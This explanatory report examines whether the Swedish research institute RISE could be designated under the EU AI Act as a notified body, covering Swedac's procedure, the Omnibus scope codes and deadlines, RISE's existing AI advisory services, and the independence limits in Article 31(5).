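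**Remote biometric identification** includes cameras that recognise banned visitors in a stadium crowd. It excludes a phone that checks its owner's face, because the phone only confirms a claimed identity. The provider of a remote identification system needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Whether the stadium operator may use the cameras depends mainly on data protection law.

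None of RISE's notifications covers the stadium system. No product law in Annex I covers biometric identification, so RISE would need a designation under the AI Act itself. Even with that designation, RISE could not assess every biometric identification system. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. If the provider built the system on a general-purpose AI model from its own corporate group, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for AI, is generally responsible for assessing it. The Commission must then assign the work to a notified body designated under the AI Act, and the provider pays that body directly.

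## What RISE would need to be designated for AI, and whether its advisory work stands in the way

RISE has no known designation under the AI Act. To obtain one, it would have to apply to Swedac, specify the kinds of AI it wants to assess, and show that it has the necessary staff and independence. It could hire the staff, but independence is harder to show because RISE also advises companies on their AI systems.

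### The application

The European Commission's *Article 29*, an online copy of that provision as amended, requires an applicant to describe its assessment activities, the procedures it would use and the types of AI system for which it claims competence. The applicant must enclose an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other documents that prove its competence. RISE would also have to enclose documents from its designations under product laws, and Swedac may use these to speed up the procedure.

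The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for describing an assessor's scope. The list, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has codes for the product law or biometric use and codes for the underlying technology. Three of the systems discussed earlier would probably need these:

| System | Product law or use | Technology |
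|---|---|---|
| AI gas monitor for a mine | AIP 0105, explosive atmospheres | AIH 0202, signal and audio data |
| Respirator with a trained airflow model | AIP 0109, protective equipment | AIH 0202, signal and audio data |
| Stadium cameras that recognise banned visitors | AIB 0201, remote biometric identification | AIH 0204, image and video |

RISE would probably also need AIH 0205, the code for systems that learn from their environment, to assess a gas monitor that kept learning while in use underground. Its knowledge of explosive atmospheres would therefore cover only part of what it has to prove.

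The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to always have access to enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, data and data computing. It may subcontract work, but needs enough expertise of its own to judge the results. It must also have liability insurance, protect confidentiality, meet cybersecurity requirements and follow procedures that take account of a provider's size. RISE already meets similar requirements on insurance and confidentiality as a notified body for products, so the main hurdles are AI expertise and the rules on independence.

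Swedac would also have to prepare. Under the European Commission's *Article 28*, the people who assess an applicant cannot also decide whether to notify it. Swedac's staff would need expertise in fields such as AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights, which is far from the usual work of accrediting laboratories. Swedac may notify only bodies that have satisfied Article 31, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, a law firm's copy of the provision. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object if the notification rests on an accreditation certificate, or two months if it rests on other evidence.

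### Bodies already notified under product law

The original Act let notified bodies under the Section A product laws also assess the AI in those products, without a time limit. Their authority first had to check them against four paragraphs of Article 31, on independence from providers, conflicting activities, professional competence and in-house AI expertise. The Omnibus kept this power in Article 43(3) but requires evidence of the check in the existing notification. It also requires these bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

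RISE's relevant notifications cover explosive atmospheres, protective equipment and radio equipment. Nothing public shows that Swedac examined RISE's knowledge of AI when it granted them, and the register defines their scope by product group. RISE therefore probably cannot use the power today.

Even a body that qualifies gains little from the power, because the AI requirements for regulated products apply only from 2 August 2028, six months after the application deadline. Until then, its only clients will be makers who want an early assessment. The law is also unclear about how long the power lasts. The preamble to the Omnibus describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article sets only a deadline for applications and no end date for the power. If the preamble is right, a body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 would have to turn AI clients away. RISE would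 be wise to apply well before the deadline.

Under the preamble, the deadline applies to bodies that aim to assess high-risk AI, so RISE could presumably ignore it and keep its other product work. But it would then have to refuse to assess the AI gas monitor, because the AI requirements are part of the product assessment.

The Omnibus makes applying somewhat easier, because RISE would need to apply only once to be designated for all the Section A laws under which it is a notified body. A body can also apply under the AI Act and a product law together, but only where the product law provides for a joint application. The preamble gives the two medical device regulations as examples, but RISE left the medical device field when it sold RISE MNB. The three Section A laws under which RISE is still a notified body date from 2014 and 2016, and would probably need to be amended before it could apply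 jointly.

### Sweden's authorities and the wait for standards

The Swedish government decided on 4 June 2026 which authorities would handle the AI Act. Under Regeringen's *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen* (2026), the Medical Products Agency designates and notifies assessors for AI in medical devices, including in vitro diagnostics, and Swedac does this for all other AI. An application from RISE, including one for biometric systems, would therefore go to Swedac.

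The assignment runs only until 31 December 2026, and what applies after that is unconfirmed. A government inquiry, SOU 2025:101, proposed a permanent ordinance with the same division of work, and Swedac supported it. The government may adopt that ordinance or extend the assignment. If it does neither, the Omnibus would provide a partial fallback, because an authority that handles notifications under a Section A law also handles joint applications under that law and the AI Act, unless the member state chooses another.

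Swedac's *Betänkandet Anpassningar till AI-förordningen* (2026), its reply of 23 February to the inquiry, raises the more serious concern that accreditation may be too slow. The Act's requirements for notified bodies are very general, and an accreditation body often needs standards or implementing acts to know what to assess. These tend to arrive when a law takes effect or later, and Swedac wrote that efforts to change this had not helped so far. Manufacturers need notified bodies well before the law takes effect, since an assessment takes time and may lead to changes in the product.

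Swedish law makes accreditation the main rule but allows other ways of judging a body's competence. Swedac wants to keep those alternatives available, although it noted that Sweden has not used them in any field and that drafting the rules could take time. The warning is credible, partly because Swedac is the accreditation body and has no obvious reason to play down its own method. However, Swedac gave the warning five months before the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The delay gives Swedac and the standards organisations more time, but does not ensure that the standards will be ready.

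European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, has already chosen ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as its preferred basis for accrediting assessors under Annex VII. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) support the choice in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* because the Annex VII procedure includes an examination of technical documentation as well as an audit. They work at Germany's accreditation body but write in their own names. RISE already holds accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, so it would need to extend that accreditation to AI rather than start again. Swedac said the association's broader work on AI was at an early stage.

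The AI Act would also change how Swedac supervises RISE. Swedac now responds to doubts about a notified body by reviewing the body's accreditation. Under the AI Act, it could also impose fines and issue orders backed by penalties. Swedac told the government that it might need more resources for this.

Since 1 October 2026, notified bodies in Sweden have also had a duty that does not concern AI. Swedac's *Föreskrifter om ändring i Styrelsen för ackreditering och teknisk kontrolls föreskrifter* (2026), also known as STAFS 2026:4, requires them to give priority, as far as possible, to equipment on an EU crisis list when it requires a notified body. They must make reasonable efforts to increase their testing capacity for such equipment, and the priority must not impose disproportionate costs on the manufacturers who applied. Four of the directives behind the rule, including the one on explosive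 atmospheres, are among RISE's nine laws. In a crisis, RISE might therefore have to make other clients wait longer, including those with AI products.

### What RISE has shown it can do with AI

RISE's best-documented service under the AI Act is risk classification. The first client for this service was Gimic, whose cameras and AI models look for defects in manufactured parts such as gears. RISE reports that Gimic filled in a form about its system and took part in a workshop, and that RISE then wrote a report with a classification and recommendations. RISE classified the system as low risk, but warned that the risk level could rise if Gimic sold the system for critical infrastructure or as part of a safety system.

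The service is part of CitCom.ai, an EU facility for testing AI in cities. CitCom.ai has 32 partners in 11 member states and gives start-ups and smaller firms subsidised access. RISE offers a similar service with AgrifoodTEF, the corresponding facility for farming and food. AgrifoodTEF's *Roadmap for AI Act Risk Level Classification* describes four steps over three to four weeks: a questionnaire, a workshop, RISE's analysis and a final workshop. The client receives a preliminary risk classification and a table of gaps in its compliance.

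AgrifoodTEF's catalogue lists this under "conformity assessment", but it is not conformity assessment in the Act's sense. The same page describes the results as preliminary guidance that depends on the client's documentation. A notified body has to establish whether a system meets the high-risk requirements, while classification only determines whether they apply. The two services show that RISE has staff who know the Act and can discuss a system with its developers, but not that RISE has completed a technical assessment of a high-risk system.

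A project with Swedish market surveillance authorities is more revealing, because RISE's team was frank about its difficulties. It ran from June 2024 to June 2025 with one million kronor from Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency. In Vinnova's *Capacity enhancement for more efficient AI regulation*, the team reports that it only partly achieved its goals. It analysed gaps in the authorities' capacity, particularly in testing, and built contacts with the government inquiry. But it thought it could have focused more on how AI products work, and it underestimated how hard researchers and authorities would find it to understand each other's fields. A notified body has to combine knowledge of both fields. The project was small, so it is weak evidence of what a permanent unit could do.

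RISE's *AI as a tool for certification* (2023) discusses how certifiers could use language models to summarise product documents or check applicants' qualifications, but not how to certify an AI system. It also mentions that RISE has around 130 test beds, some of which can test products, for example through penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. That experience would help RISE assess systems against the Act's cybersecurity requirement, but not judge their training data or human oversight.

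RISE would also need to have its technical staff and auditors work together. Jacobs and colleagues argue that inspecting a system once is inconclusive if the system keeps learning or its workings are opaque, unless the assessor also examines how the provider's organisation handles changes and unexpected behaviour. They criticised the Commission's draft of the Omnibus because it could have allowed auditing the organisation without testing the AI itself. The final text keeps both the audit and the tests. RISE's certification business already audits management systems and examines products, which gives it an advantage over a body that does only one.

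### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI. RISE is accredited to certify management systems in other fields, but it is unconfirmed whether its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. A client can check by looking for the standard by name in Swedac's register.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would not show that an AI system meets the AI Act, because it covers an organisation's routines, not a particular system. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a body accredited only to certify management systems lacks the competence to assess technical systems. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore not qualify RISE to carry out the full assessment under Annex VII.

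ISO/IEC 42001 also predates the Act and does not follow its requirements. European standards organisations have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires. Only harmonised standards give a provider the presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 may still help a firm organise its documents and responsibilities before an assessment.

### Whether RISE is independent enough

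In June 2025 RISE offered itself as a neutral party that could verify AI systems. It also opposed a Swedish AI safety institute and preferred an applied research programme, which it could hope to join as a research institute, so it had an interest in the outcome. SOU 2025:101 came out four months later, and it is unconfirmed whether RISE replied to it.

The AI Act bars a notified body from consultancy that might conflict with its independence. RISE advises AI developers and does research with companies, so it may be unable to certify some of the systems those companies bring to market.

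Article 31(5) of the AI Act bars a notified body, its top management and its assessment staff from taking any direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. EU product laws that follow the common model limit the equivalent ban to the products that the body assesses, but the AI Act has no such limit. Read literally, it would stop RISE from helping anyone to develop a high-risk system, even one that another notified body later assesses. A research institute with AI projects would find that hard to accept.

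The literal reading is probably too broad, because it would also forbid a notified body to use any high-risk AI, while the Act's preceding paragraph allows the use of assessed systems that the body needs for its operations. The ban on consultancy is narrower, because it covers activities that might conflict with the body's judgement in the assessments for which it is notified. General training on the Act would hardly do so, but advice on designing a particular high-risk system could. The Commission has planned guidelines on the competence and designation of assessors, according to a document on IPEX, a website where the EU's parliaments exchange information. These guidelines could settle how far the ban goes.

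RISE gives advice, but it is less clear how much of it concerns high-risk AI. Gimic's system was low-risk, so RISE's work on it did not involve developing high-risk AI. The AgrifoodTEF service is more problematic, because its report may suggest changes that would lower a system's risk class. Suppose RISE advised the maker of the gas monitor to let a conventional circuit trigger the shutdown and to use AI only to forecast gas levels. If RISE later had to decide whether the AI was still a safety component, it would be judging its own advice.

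Joint research can create a conflict of interest even if RISE gives no advice. A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. If RISE developed a gas-detection model with one company, a rival could reasonably object to RISE assessing the rival's product. Testing a finished system for a fee is different because it is part of an assessor's normal work.

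The objection therefore holds for some clients, but it does not rule out RISE as a notified body for AI. RISE already combines research, advice and notified-body work under product laws that also restrict consultancy, and Swedac has accepted this. That is a useful precedent, but Swedac would have to apply the AI Act's broader wording.

RISE could keep advisers and assessors in separate units, as it largely does now. This stops people from assessing their own work, and the Act requires impartiality procedures throughout the organisation, which suggests that the legislature expected some bodies to combine assessment with other work. But Article 31(5) applies to the body itself as well as its staff. RISE's researchers and certifiers work in the same legal entity, so separate units may not be enough when both serve the same client.

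Excluding clients case by case deals with that problem better. ISO/IEC 17065 already forbids a certifier, and any other part of the same legal entity, from providing consultancy to its certification clients. It defines consultancy as taking part in the design, manufacture or similar work on the product, so merely classifying a system would not count, but suggesting a redesign might. RISE would need to keep a register of its advice and research partners and turn away systems it had helped to shape. Those clients could go to a notified body elsewhere in the EU, so the effect on them would be moderate. The effect on RISE could be greater, because the firms it advises are also the most likely to ask it for a certificate.

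A separate company, like RISE MNB, would give the clearest legal separation, but setting it up would be expensive and slow. More than a year passed between RISE MNB's founding and its designation. A new company could not simply take over RISE's accreditation, and it would need its own permanent access to AI specialists in a market that may stay small for years.

A separate company that held only an AI designation could not certify the gas monitor, because the notified body assesses the AI as part of the product. RISE would have to move its notification for explosive atmospheres to that company too, or keep the AI designation itself and use the company as a subcontractor, which would again raise the question of RISE's own independence. A separate company would suit biometric systems better, since they need no product notification, but there is little public evidence that RISE has the expertise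 to assess them. For the products RISE already knows, excluding individual clients seems more practical, provided that Swedac accepts the narrower reading of Article 31.
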